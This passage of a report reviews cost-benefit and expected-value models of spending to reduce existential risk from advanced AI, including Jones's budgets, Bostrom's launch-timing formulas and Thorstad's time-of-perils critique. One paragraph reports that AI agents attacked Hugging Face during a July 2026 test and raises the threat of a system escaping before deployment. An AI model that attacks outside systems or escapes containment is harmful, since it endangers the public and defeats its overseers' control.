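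For his full results, Jones assumes that the risk over ten years is 1% and that spending could in principle remove half of it. He also assumes that spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, optimal spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. If the risk is 0.5%, the optimal figure is 8.3%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life from wide ranges. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the simulations the best budget was at least 1%, and in 33% it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. All these figures give future generations no weight. When Jones adds one future generation as large as the present one, the main recommendation rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

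These budgets are too large by Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of an $85,000 income for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the model, this spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction of 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. To calculate how far spending reduces the risk, Jones measures it in ten-year blocks of income, but he measures the value of life in single years of consumption. If both are measured in single years, the first dollars spent return less than half their cost, and the best budget under his main assumptions is zero. Spending would have to be about two and a half times as effective before any of it returned more than it cost.

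Jones's main assumptions are much more pessimistic about prevention than Shulman and Thornley's. In his model, spending $400 billion, about 1.4% of a year's American GDP, would reduce the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that the same sum would reduce it by 0.1 percentage points, twenty times as much. The high value of life makes effective prevention worth a lot, but whether to spend anything at all depends on how effective it is, which neither paper measures.

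### From small private risks to a shared catastrophe

Wage studies look at workers who accept slightly different risks of individual death. An AI catastrophe would kill many people at once, so the values estimated from these studies may not apply.

The size of the risk is a problem for Jones's estimate but hardly for Shulman and Thornley's. Their package lowers an American's risk of death by about 1 in 18,000 a year, which is close to the changes that such studies examine. Jones gets $100,000 for avoiding a 1% risk by assuming that people would pay a hundred times as much as they would to avoid the usual 1 in 10,000. Few people could pay more than a year's income, and each further dollar would be harder to give up than the last.

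Reducing the risk could be worth more because everyone faces it together. When a worker dies in an accident, the family can live on the wages, but nobody would survive extinction to inherit them. A catastrophe that spared 4 billion people would also leave them in a ruined world, and a count of deaths omits that loss. Shulman and Thornley add that British and American agencies have recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than on preventing accidental deaths, because cancer is a worse way to die. They think preventing deaths from nuclear winter and engineered diseases should also be valued more highly.

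People who would pay to save their friends and neighbours also care about those people's tax bills. Shulman and Thornley accept that the benefits and costs to others cancel out if an analyst adds both concerns to the calculation.

A shared risk also makes the benefits of government spending less predictable. A rule that makes cars safer saves a fairly predictable number of people every year. But the 181,500 lives in Shulman and Thornley's calculation are an average. There is a 0.1% chance that the package saves at least 180 million Americans from a global catastrophe, and a 99.9% chance that it prevents no such deaths. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis treats the car rule and the package as equally good if their averages are equal. Someone who thinks very small probabilities deserve less weight would disagree.

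### The unproven effect of spending

Road engineers can compare the number of deaths before and after they install a crash barrier, but nobody can do the same for a global catastrophe. A decade without one is almost equally likely with or without the package, so if none happens this decade, there will still be almost no evidence about whether the money helped.

A package can also pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even if some of its measures aren't worth their cost. A proper analysis would test each measure separately, and if the package only just breaks even, some measures probably fail. Shulman and Thornley's own example of overlapping measures strengthens this concern. They imagine a 10% risk that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% risk that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first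 risk and better detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would reduce it by only another 0.25.

A government might reject this kind of analysis as too speculative. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of an air-pollution rule. The agency said that such figures had conveyed more certainty than was justified. Critics called the decision a dangerous abdication. The evidence on air pollution is far better than any evidence on AI catastrophe, so an agency that finds air-pollution estimates too uncertain is unlikely to accept estimates for AI. The decision also weakens Shulman and Thornley's argument that their proposal only extends a standard tool of American government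 to a new area.

A government that leaves the effect out of its calculation and spends nothing is acting as if the effect were too small to matter. For AI research and governance, that means assuming that $10 billion of work has less than about a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. This seems hard to defend for well-chosen work, though work that speeds up dangerous systems could have no benefit or do harm.

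### Why self-interest alone leaves the work undone

Reducing catastrophic risk is a collective-action problem. Everyone benefits if enough people contribute, but each person does better by leaving the work to others. As Shulman and Thornley point out, working for a safer world is therefore in few people's self-interest.

Their own figures show how wide the gap is. The $400 billion package costs about $1,200 for each of 330 million Americans. If everyone pays, the average American alive today gets a risk reduction worth almost $1,600, so a purely selfish voter should support the tax. If one person donates $1,200 to the same work and nobody else does, the donor's own extra safety is worth less than a thousandth of a cent, assuming the donation has the package's average effect per dollar. The total benefit to the donor, a spouse and three children is still less than a hundredth of a cent.

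The result changes only if the donor also counts strangers' lives. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 5 million lives worldwide on average, or one for every $80,000, so a $1,200 donation would save about 0.015 lives. At $80,000 per life, this is far cheaper than the $7 million that American agencies will spend to save a life, although health programmes in poor countries might save people alive today for less.

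A person's own lifetime risk can justify voting for a policy that binds everyone, but not giving up a well-paid job for safety research, even if the risk of dying is several per cent. Anyone who makes that sacrifice needs another motive, such as concern for people outside their family or enjoyment of the work. Shulman and Thornley look to longtermists to make such sacrifices, because longtermists also care about present people and are willing to do what selfish people would leave to others. Politicians have little incentive to take this on while most voters know little about the risk.

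Countries face the same problem. The United States would pay for the whole package, but fewer than one in 20 of the people protected would live there. A country with a fifth of America's population and a fifth of its value of a statistical life would get only a twenty-fifth of the benefit, or about $26 billion, and could not justify the package on its own. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries form a coalition. A measure that cost $1 trillion and reduced risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone under their cautious assumptions, but several countries could split the cost and each gain more than it paid. They would first have to agree on who pays, and each would be tempted to let the others pay.

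### How much longtermism would add

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to campaign for a policy that funds every measure that passes a cost-benefit test. They claim this policy would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad.

They give two reasons. The first is that the best ways to save many lives soon, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, are also among the best ways to prevent extinction. The second is that returns diminish steeply. The world spends little on these risks, so a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would already fund the most effective measures, leaving less risk for each later measure to remove.

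They accept that a longtermist government would still do some things differently. It would give less priority to preventing nuclear war, which Ord thinks has a 5% chance of happening this century but only a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. It would also pay for refuges, well-equipped shelters whose occupants could survive a disaster and rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save few of the people alive today, so they fail a cost-benefit test that counts only those people.

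Shulman and Thornley argue that cost-benefit analysis can justify spending on refuges if it includes altruistic willingness to pay, the amount that citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments. In 2017, the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein proposed counting such sums. The US Department of Justice provided some precedent when it assessed a rule on access to public buildings and considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to people who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

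The $5 is an illustration, but Shulman and Thornley cite surveys that suggest people care more about humanity's survival when they think about the long term. Even with the $5 included, the analysis counts future people only as far as living people want to pay for them. A longtermist could persuade citizens to care more but could not ask the government to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

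The claim that little would be lost is much less secure than the case for spending more than governments do now. Shulman and Thornley do not estimate how much existential risk either policy would remove. They illustrate the overlap with a graph, but say that the position of each measure is provisional and the scale is not exact.

Returns in their pathogen example don't diminish fast enough to support "almost as much" either. The first measure removes 0.5 points of risk and the second 0.25, so a government that stopped after the first would get only two-thirds of the available reduction. The claim holds only if the measures that fail the cost-benefit test reduce risk far less than those that pass it, and this could easily be false for AI.

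Research grants are cheap, but the most effective protection might be to slow the development of dangerous systems for years. Shulman and Thornley say that very cautious regulation and paying researchers to do other things would burden the present generation, partly by delaying cures for diseases. If safety requires slowing development, people who count only the living might reject it even though it would greatly reduce existential risk.

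## Models in which advanced AI could also lengthen existing lives

Some models focus on the deaths caused by delaying cures. In these models, advanced AI might kill everyone, but it might also let people live far longer, so slowing it down leads to some deaths as well as preventing others. Someone who cares mostly about their own lifetime may then have good reason to accept a risk of catastrophe of several per cent.

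### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky heart surgery. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which some writers use. Without surgery, a patient with severe heart disease will probably die within months. The operation might kill them today, but if it succeeds they gain many years. The disease represents ordinary mortality, about 170,000 deaths a day, and the operation represents the launch of superintelligence.

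Bostrom's simplest model has two options: launch now or never. Without superintelligence, he gives the average living person about 40 more years. After a successful launch, he assumes, new medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old today. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

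(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%.

The general version has four more symbols. The yearly chance of death is m0 before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m1 after a successful one (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. Launching now beats never launching if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

A person with a constant yearly risk m of dying lives another 1/m years on average, so the fraction is the value of life without superintelligence divided by the value of life after a successful launch. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold rises from 97% to almost 99%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years at the same quality, the threshold falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

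### Patience and diminishing returns

Most of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future, so the threshold depends on how much a person cares about distant years. Bostrom adds a pure time preference, which reduces the value of each year of life by a fixed percentage for every year one has to wait for it.

With a discount rate ρ, a life with yearly death risk m is worth 1/(m + ρ) years. At 3%, the 40 years shrink to 18.2 and the 1,400 years to 32.6. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the threshold is therefore 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44%. The table applies the same calculation to Bostrom's three discount rates, assuming equal quality of life before and after launch.

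| Yearly discount rate | Threshold if success gives 1,400 years | Threshold if success gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 33% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 21% |
| 3% | 44% | 15% |
| 5% | 32% | 11% |

Even the lowest of these thresholds is above the 1% to 8% over 40 years that most of the forecasts imply, though they cover a period rather than a single launch. Someone who considers only their own life expectancy and has only these two options should launch.

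People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Ten more years probably matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would live 1,390. Bostrom represents this by raising the number of discounted years to the power 0.74, a typical value from health economics. That lowers the 44% threshold to about 35%.

This adjustment may be too small. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once. With his exponent, a person would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of immediate death for the same prize. Many people would surely refuse that too. No one has lived long enough to show how much people value their thousandth year. If someone thinks a successful launch would make the rest of their life only 5% more valuable, they should accept a risk of at most about 5%, however many years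 it adds.

### When to launch

A 2% risk still matters even though it is far below the 97% threshold, because people could also launch later, when the risk might be lower. In the report's opening example, removing one percentage point of risk added about three months to the life expectancy of a person with 40 years left. If a successful launch would give that person 1,400 years, removing one point of launch risk adds 14 years, which makes safety work that causes no delay more than fifty times as valuable.

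But in Bostrom's model, delaying the launch by a year also gives the same person a 2.5% chance of dying before it, which lowers their life expectancy by about 33 years. Cutting the launch risk from 2% to 1% is therefore worth a delay of about five months. A 3% discount rate hardly changes that figure, because it shrinks the gain from lower risk and the loss from delay by similar proportions. If a successful launch gives only 60 years of life, the same cut is worth a delay of about 15 months.

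Bostrom's timing model finds the best launch date when the risk starts at p0 and safety work removes a fixed share g of what remains each year. In continuous time, the rate of decline is r = −ln(1 − g). A person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens after t years, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) / m1

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

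(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

If the risk is already lower than this, the best choice is to launch at once. The table gives some results without discounting.

| Share of risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
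| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The best wait before launching advanced AI is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate, because slow progress makes waiting nearly useless and very fast progress soon removes most of the risk. At a starting risk of 2%, launching at once is best for a person unless safety work removes about 70% of the remaining risk every year.

Discounting at 3% lengthens the nine-year wait to about 11 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to under 7 years. It never falls below about three and a half years, however good that life is, because launching sooner also lowers the chance of reaching it.

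The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes a constant 2.5% annual risk of death, which gives the right average lifespan but places too many deaths early, since most people die late in life. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or under 0.8% of 8 billion people. At that rate, cutting the risk from 2% to 1% would justify a delay of up to about 17 months for the population as a whole, rather than five months.

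Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, but the formula shows what follows from maximising one's own expected years of life. If safety work removes 10% of the risk a year, a person with that goal should accept a 19% chance that everyone dies.

### A pause just before deployment

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system and can test it directly. In his more detailed model, progress is very fast for the first weeks or months after that, fast for about another year, slower for several years, and finally very slow. Bostrom summarizes the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": the best plan is often to pause for some months or a few years between completing the system and deploying it widely, and in some scenarios it is also better to build the system sooner so that this productive stage comes earlier.

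A pause of fixed length is worse than one that depends on evidence. In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and seven levels of risk from 1% to 99% are equally likely. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. The average risk is 50% before any test and about 20% after a single pass. Further passes justify an earlier launch, while failures justify a longer pause. Adjusting the pause this way helps only if the people in charge are willing to wait when the system fails.

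The argument for a late pause also assumes that a finished system does no harm before deployment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption. A more capable system that escaped in this way could cause the catastrophe that the pause was meant to prevent.

Bostrom doesn't recommend a policy based on his models, partly because nobody can simply choose a launch date. A pause might drive development into less cooperative countries or secret military projects. It might come too early and discredit later calls for caution, or it might become permanent. If computer hardware kept improving during a pause, progress afterward could be sudden and more dangerous. Without probabilities, these possible effects can't show that a pause would do more harm than good.

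### Humanity's survival in place of one person's

In a simpler timing model from 2021, which Bostrom summarises in his paper, Damon Binder treats humanity's survival as the goal. Waiting exposes humanity to other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, while launching advanced AI carries a one-time risk that falls as safety work advances. The best time to launch is when the chance of success is rising at the same percentage rate as the other dangers are reducing humanity's chance of surviving until then.

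Let h be the yearly background risk and r the rate at which safety work reduces the launch risk. The best time to launch is then when the launch risk has fallen to

h / (h + r)

Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining launch risk each year. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, people should wait until the launch risk is just under 1%. Starting from a risk of 50%, that takes about 38 years. If the yearly risk while waiting is instead one person's 2.5% chance of dying, the wait should end when the launch risk reaches 19%, after about nine years, which is almost the same result as in Bostrom's model.

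Calculations about an individual's survival and about humanity's survival can use the same AI forecasts. They differ because an individual is much more likely to die in a given year than a species is to go extinct. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive can accept waiting decades for advanced AI, although many people now alive would die in the meantime.

### Growth against longer lives

AI might make people richer rather than healthier. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when rapid progress in AI is worth a risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on γ, the number economists use to describe how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, but when γ is 2 or more, satisfaction approaches a ceiling.

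Jones finds that the gains from AI can justify a 1-in-3 chance of extinction under log utility. If γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2 or 3, the tolerable risk falls to 2% or less in a scenario where AI raises economic growth to 10% a year.

A simplified calculation shows why a ceiling matters so much. Jones's 2025 paper valued the rest of an average American's life at 180 years of consumption, or about 4.5 years of consumption for each of 40 remaining years. With log utility, a year is worth 4.5 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. A tenfold increase in consumption raises that value from 4.5 to 6.8, which justifies a risk of up to 1 − 4.5/6.8, or 34%. A thousandfold increase would justify a risk of up to 61%.

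With γ at 2, the value of a year is 5.5 − 1/c. It starts at 4.5 and cannot exceed 5.5, so even unlimited wealth would justify at most an 18% risk. Jones's 2% is far lower, partly because incomes would keep growing without AI. Jones shows that the acceptable risk stays low even with explosive growth, provided that utility has a ceiling.

Longer lives change the result because extra years add value even when the value of consumption within each year has a ceiling. If AI also halves the death rate, even someone with a γ of 3 would accept an extinction risk of about 25%. A person whose γ is 2 or 3 should therefore reject a 5% risk of extinction if they expect AI to bring mainly more goods, but accept it if they expect AI to halve their risk of dying from everything else.

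Jones's basic question largely leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension* (Houlden, 2024) adds it. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code that calculated the best pauses. The corrected results show that a pause is best for some settings where the original results did not.

### Why old and young want different dates

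Delay is worst for people who have little time left. The next table repeats the earlier calculation for the three people in the opening example. It gives the longest delay each should accept to reduce the launch risk from 2% to 1%, if a successful launch gives everyone 1,400 years.

| Expected years left without AI | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1 month |
| 40 | 5 months |
| 75 | 10 months |

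The calculation assumes a constant risk of death at each age, which understates the gap. A healthy child is very unlikely to die in the next ten years, so the child could wait much longer than ten months.

Without life-extending AI, all three people wanted the risk reduced. Once it is included, a six-month delay that halves the risk is good for the child but bad for the other two. People who are ill or whose lives are going badly also have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch.

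Policymakers sometimes give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom thinks this usually favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have the least time left, and poor people tend to have fewer years left than rich people. But one view of fairness, on which a life is complete at about 70, favours a later launch, because launching could deprive young people of the complete life that old people have already had.

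Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people undervalue years after 70 because those years now often bring illness and loneliness, which better medicine could prevent. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but not that they would accept a risk to everyone else to do so.

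### Lives that reach beyond the next century

If people might live for centuries, self-interest can extend into the period that longtermists care about. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue in *Prudential Longtermism* that caring about this period doesn't require strong views about future generations. Prudential longtermism is true of a person if the effects of our acts on that person's expected well-being depend mainly on what happens in the far future, which here starts 100 years from now.

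In their simplest case, Gustafsson and Kosonen consider a treatment that stops ageing. A person who took it could still die of injury or illness, so they assume a yearly death rate of 0.13%, the rate for Americans aged 30 to 31 in 2019. At that rate, life expectancy is about 770 years, of which 93.7 fall within the next century and about 675 after it. Without the treatment, the person has 50 years left.

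Let q be the chance that the treatment works for this person. More than half of their expected years come after the next century if

675q > 93.7q + 50(1 − q)

The left side is the expected number of years after the century, and the right side is the expected number within it. The inequality holds if q is more than about 8%.

This supports only a weak form of the claim, in which the far future matters more than the near future. For a strong form, Gustafsson and Kosonen require 10,000 times as many expected years after the century as within it. Even a treatment that was certain to work would give less than eight times as many. Reaching 10,000 times would require a yearly risk of death of one in a million or less. They suggest that people might live that long through uploading, which means running a copy of a person's mind on a computer. Whether that would help the original person depends on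 whether the copy would be conscious and whether its survival would count as that person's survival.

The 8% also leaves out wars and extinction. Adding a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction cuts life expectancy after treatment from 770 years to about 435 and raises the required chance to about 16%. So the possibility of a very long life gives a selfish person a reason to care about extinction risks that would otherwise come long after their death.

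One natural reply is to wait and see, because a person will find out within a normal lifetime whether ageing has a cure. Almost any plan for their 300th year can wait until then, and giving up present pleasures for a longer life that probably won't happen could waste the years they do have.

That reply works for savings and careers, but an AI catastrophe in the next few decades would kill the person before they found out. Research that might produce a treatment in time can't wait either. Both involve events in this century, so an ordinary wish not to die is already reason to care about them. The prospect of living for centuries gives a person more to gain or lose, but it doesn't determine whether to hurry or wait.

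### Consent, access and speculative medicine

The surgery analogy fails because a patient decides only for themselves, while a few companies or governments could launch superintelligence on behalf of 8 billion people. Failure would also kill everyone, whereas a patient's family survives a failed operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

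Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the model maximises. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He reports no survey, and people often change their minds about unfamiliar medicine once it works. But if his guess is right, a policy based on expected years would override most people's wishes.

The calculation also assumes that everyone would get the treatments. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the now-or-never threshold based on that average would still be 77%. But for the other nine, no risk would be worth taking if AI did nothing else for them. The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as a permanent dictatorship that kept its victims alive.

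The medical advances in these models are speculative. Bostrom argues that AI systems short of superintelligence would be slow to reduce deaths, because new treatments need clinical trials and time to spread around the world. Yet his main models assume that the death rate falls as soon as superintelligence is launched. If the treatments took ten years to arrive, the 44% threshold at a 3% discount rate would drop to about 31%.

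Other research might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom grants that this could justify a much longer wait, but he doesn't estimate how likely such research is to succeed. If there were a 50% chance of reaching 1,400 years without superintelligence, the threshold would fall from 97% to 49%.

Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The modest claim is that early launch follows from one moral perspective, which Bostrom explores without recommending any policy. The charge has some basis, because Bostrom's abstract presents the surgery comparison as a fact about superintelligence, when it depends on counting only existing people and on optimistic assumptions about medicine. But his title mentions existing people, and he says he is leaving the impersonal view for later work. In earlier work from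 the impersonal perspective, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile.

### Grandparents, grandchildren and people not yet born

A person with 8 years left to live might accept a later launch of advanced AI for the sake of their grandchildren. Bostrom replies that the grandchildren might want an earlier launch for the sake of their grandparents. He concludes that concern for relatives may have little or no overall effect on the best launch date.

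The grandparent in the opening example has two children with 40 years left and three grandchildren with 75. If all six care equally about everyone in the family, each should accept a delay of about three and a half months to cut the launch risk from 2% to 1%. That is longer than the one month that self-interest alone would justify for the grandparent, and shorter than the ten months it would justify for the grandchildren. The six would now agree on a date, but it is the same date that adding up their separate interests would have given.

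The acceptable delay is longer if people care more about their children than about their parents. Counting the five younger people twice as much as the grandparent lengthens it to about four and a half months. That is still a small change, because all six people could die while they wait.

Descendants not yet born can't die of old age while the launch is delayed, but extinction would prevent them from ever living. No matching group of older relatives offsets them, because everyone's ancestors have already been born. Bostrom's argument that concern for relatives cancels out therefore doesn't extend to unborn descendants. He doesn't claim that it does, because his perspective counts only existing people, but that perspective should still include those people's wish for descendants.

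Even a moderate wish of this kind greatly lengthens the delay a person should accept. If someone with 40 years left would regret the loss of all future generations as much as the loss of their own 1,400 years, the delay they should accept to remove one percentage point of risk doubles from five months to ten. If they cared ten times as much about future generations as about those 1,400 years, the delay would be nearly five years.

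In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, a reader proposed another test of the model, in which people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. Suppose the risk of extinction from launching the AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. People who wanted only to maximize their own life expectancy would launch after about nine years, when the risk is 19% and life expectancy averages 910 years. If they accept 819 years instead, they can wait almost 20 years, and the risk falls to about 6%.

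## Expected-value models that count future generations

So far in this report, future generations have mattered only as much as living people care about them. Longtermists usually count them directly, so a happy life in the year 5000 is worth as much as a happy life today. The gain from making extinction less likely is then the reduction in its probability multiplied by the value of the whole future.

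In his 2013 article, Bostrom supposed that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years. If each person lives about 100 years, that makes 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives on average.

Bostrom had already applied this reasoning to delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Humanity loses an enormous number of possible lives each year it puts off settling space. But because galaxies last for billions of years, he concluded that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. For the same reduction, a person with 40 years left who cares only about their own life expectancy should accept a delay of about five months.

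### The size of the future

Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many people are still to come. Mammal species typically last about a million years, and 10 billion lives a century for that long would total 100 trillion (10^14). The number could be far larger if people settle other star systems or if computers can run conscious minds. Biological humans spread across the Milky Way could number 10^36 over time.

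The argument uses the expected number of future lives, which can be much larger than the most likely number. A 50% chance that nobody lives after this century only halves the expected number. If the baseline is 10 billion lives a century for one million years, a 1% chance of a trillion lives a century for 100 million years multiplies the expected number by about 100. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10^24 future lives. They also use a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted estimate of 10^14, which assumes that people never leave Earth and that digital minds never exist.

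The table compares three ways of reducing existential risk with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000. It shows the average number of lives, or the equivalent in value, saved by $100 spent on each.

| Use of $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^14 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
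| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term benefit only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century. They assume that $1 billion of well-chosen work would remove one hundredth of that risk, which is 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. Multiplying this reduction by 10^14 lives gives a billion lives for $1 billion, or 100 lives for every $100.

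Someone who thinks that AI will probably never cause a catastrophe needs a further reason to reject this argument. The 0.1% is already well below most of the forecasts for AI, and the conclusion would hold even if that figure were a thousand times too high. On the restricted estimate, $100 would then save 0.1 lives, still four times as many as the same money spent on bednets would save.

But the evidence for the AI figures is thin. Astronomers can count asteroids and estimate how often large ones hit Earth, whereas Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety. On the restricted estimate, AI is the only one of the three causes that beats bednets. The case for asteroids is better evidenced but depends on a much larger future than the case for AI, which relies on their judgement about what money can achieve.

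### Why continuing danger shortens the future

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that people should maximise expected value and that future lives count fully. He objects that longtermists often assume both a high risk now and a very long future, although the future would be short if the risk stayed high.

In his simplest model, every century is worth v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

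v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + ... = v(1 − r)/r

The future is therefore worth four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, 49 centuries if it is 2%, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose people remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave all later risks unchanged. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus everything that may follow. The gain is

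f × r × v/r = f × v

The gain from removing a given fraction of this century's risk doesn't depend on r, because r cancels out. If r is 2%, removing a tenth of the risk raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points. Survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. If r is 20%, removing a tenth of the risk raises the chance of survival by 2 points, but survival is worth only five centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. Removing all of this century's risk gains only one century, because the risk returns in the next.

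At 10 billion lives a century, a tenth of a century is still a billion lives. If the risk stays at 2% a century, Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion of AI work would save 1/100,000 of 50 centuries, or 5 million lives. That is 0.5 lives for every $100, twenty times as many as bednets save. But this is a narrow margin for figures that rest on judgement, because bednets would do better if the AI figures were more than 20 times too optimistic, compared with 4,000 times on the restricted estimate.

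Thorstad also considers what happens if the value of a century grows. If the Nth century from now is worth N times as much as the present one, removing a tenth of this century's 2% risk gains as much value as five present-day centuries. If it is worth N² times as much, the gain is 495 centuries. With a 20% risk, the gain is half a century in the first case and four and a half centuries in the second. Growth strengthens the longtermist argument most when the risk is small. But Thorstad points out that demographers expect the world's population to shrink eventually, so growth on this scale would probably require people to settle space.

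Present action might also make every future century safer. If humanity faces a 2% risk in every century, cutting that risk by a tenth in all of them would add about five and a half centuries to its expected future. But it is hard to think of anything people could do now that would still reduce the risk by that much in 5,000 years.

### The time of perils

The longtermist argument is much stronger if the danger is temporary. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now and will be far lower if humanity gets through this period. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls to s for good. A safe future is worth V = v(1 − s)/s, and removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains

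f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V

The first part of the gain comes within the dangerous period and is always less than one century. The second part comes from a better chance of reaching the safe period. If the risk is 2% this century and 0.01% in every later one, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains 0.2% of an expected 10,000 centuries, or 20 centuries. That is 200 times the gain if the risk stayed at 2% in every century.

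The next table shows how the gain depends on the length of the dangerous period, assuming people remove a tenth of this century's risk and the risk after that period is 0.01% per century.

| Length of the dangerous period | Gain if the risk is 2% a century | Gain if the risk is 20% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 centuries | 200 centuries |
| 2 centuries | 19.6 centuries | 160 centuries |
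| 10 centuries | 16.7 centuries | 27 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 13.7 centuries | 3 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 7.5 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

Thorstad concludes that the dangerous period must be short, but he is mainly addressing people who put the risk at about 20% a century. Humanity would almost certainly not survive 50 centuries at that level of risk, but it would have a 36% chance at 2% a century. Someone who thinks the risk is low can therefore allow thousands of years for the danger to pass.

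These models still depend on a large fall in the risk. If it drops only from 2% to 1% a century, the gain is a fifth of a century. The gain is also small if the risk has been 0.01% all along, because there is very little risk to remove.

### Will later centuries be safer?

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularized the idea of a time of perils, thought that humanity had gained power faster than wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad replies that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why this should happen or how it would reduce the risk enough. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people. Even a world government would therefore have less than seven times as many citizens to protect as either country does, and so less than seven times as much reason to act, but the risk has to fall by a factor of 200 to get from 2% to 0.01%.

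In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, consumption raises existential risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should move workers and research into safety. Under some conditions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

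Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that it applies to the main dangers. AI and engineered pathogens are dangerous because of new technology, not because people consume more. Safety technology can also create risks, since a device that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also deflect one towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the cost to others.

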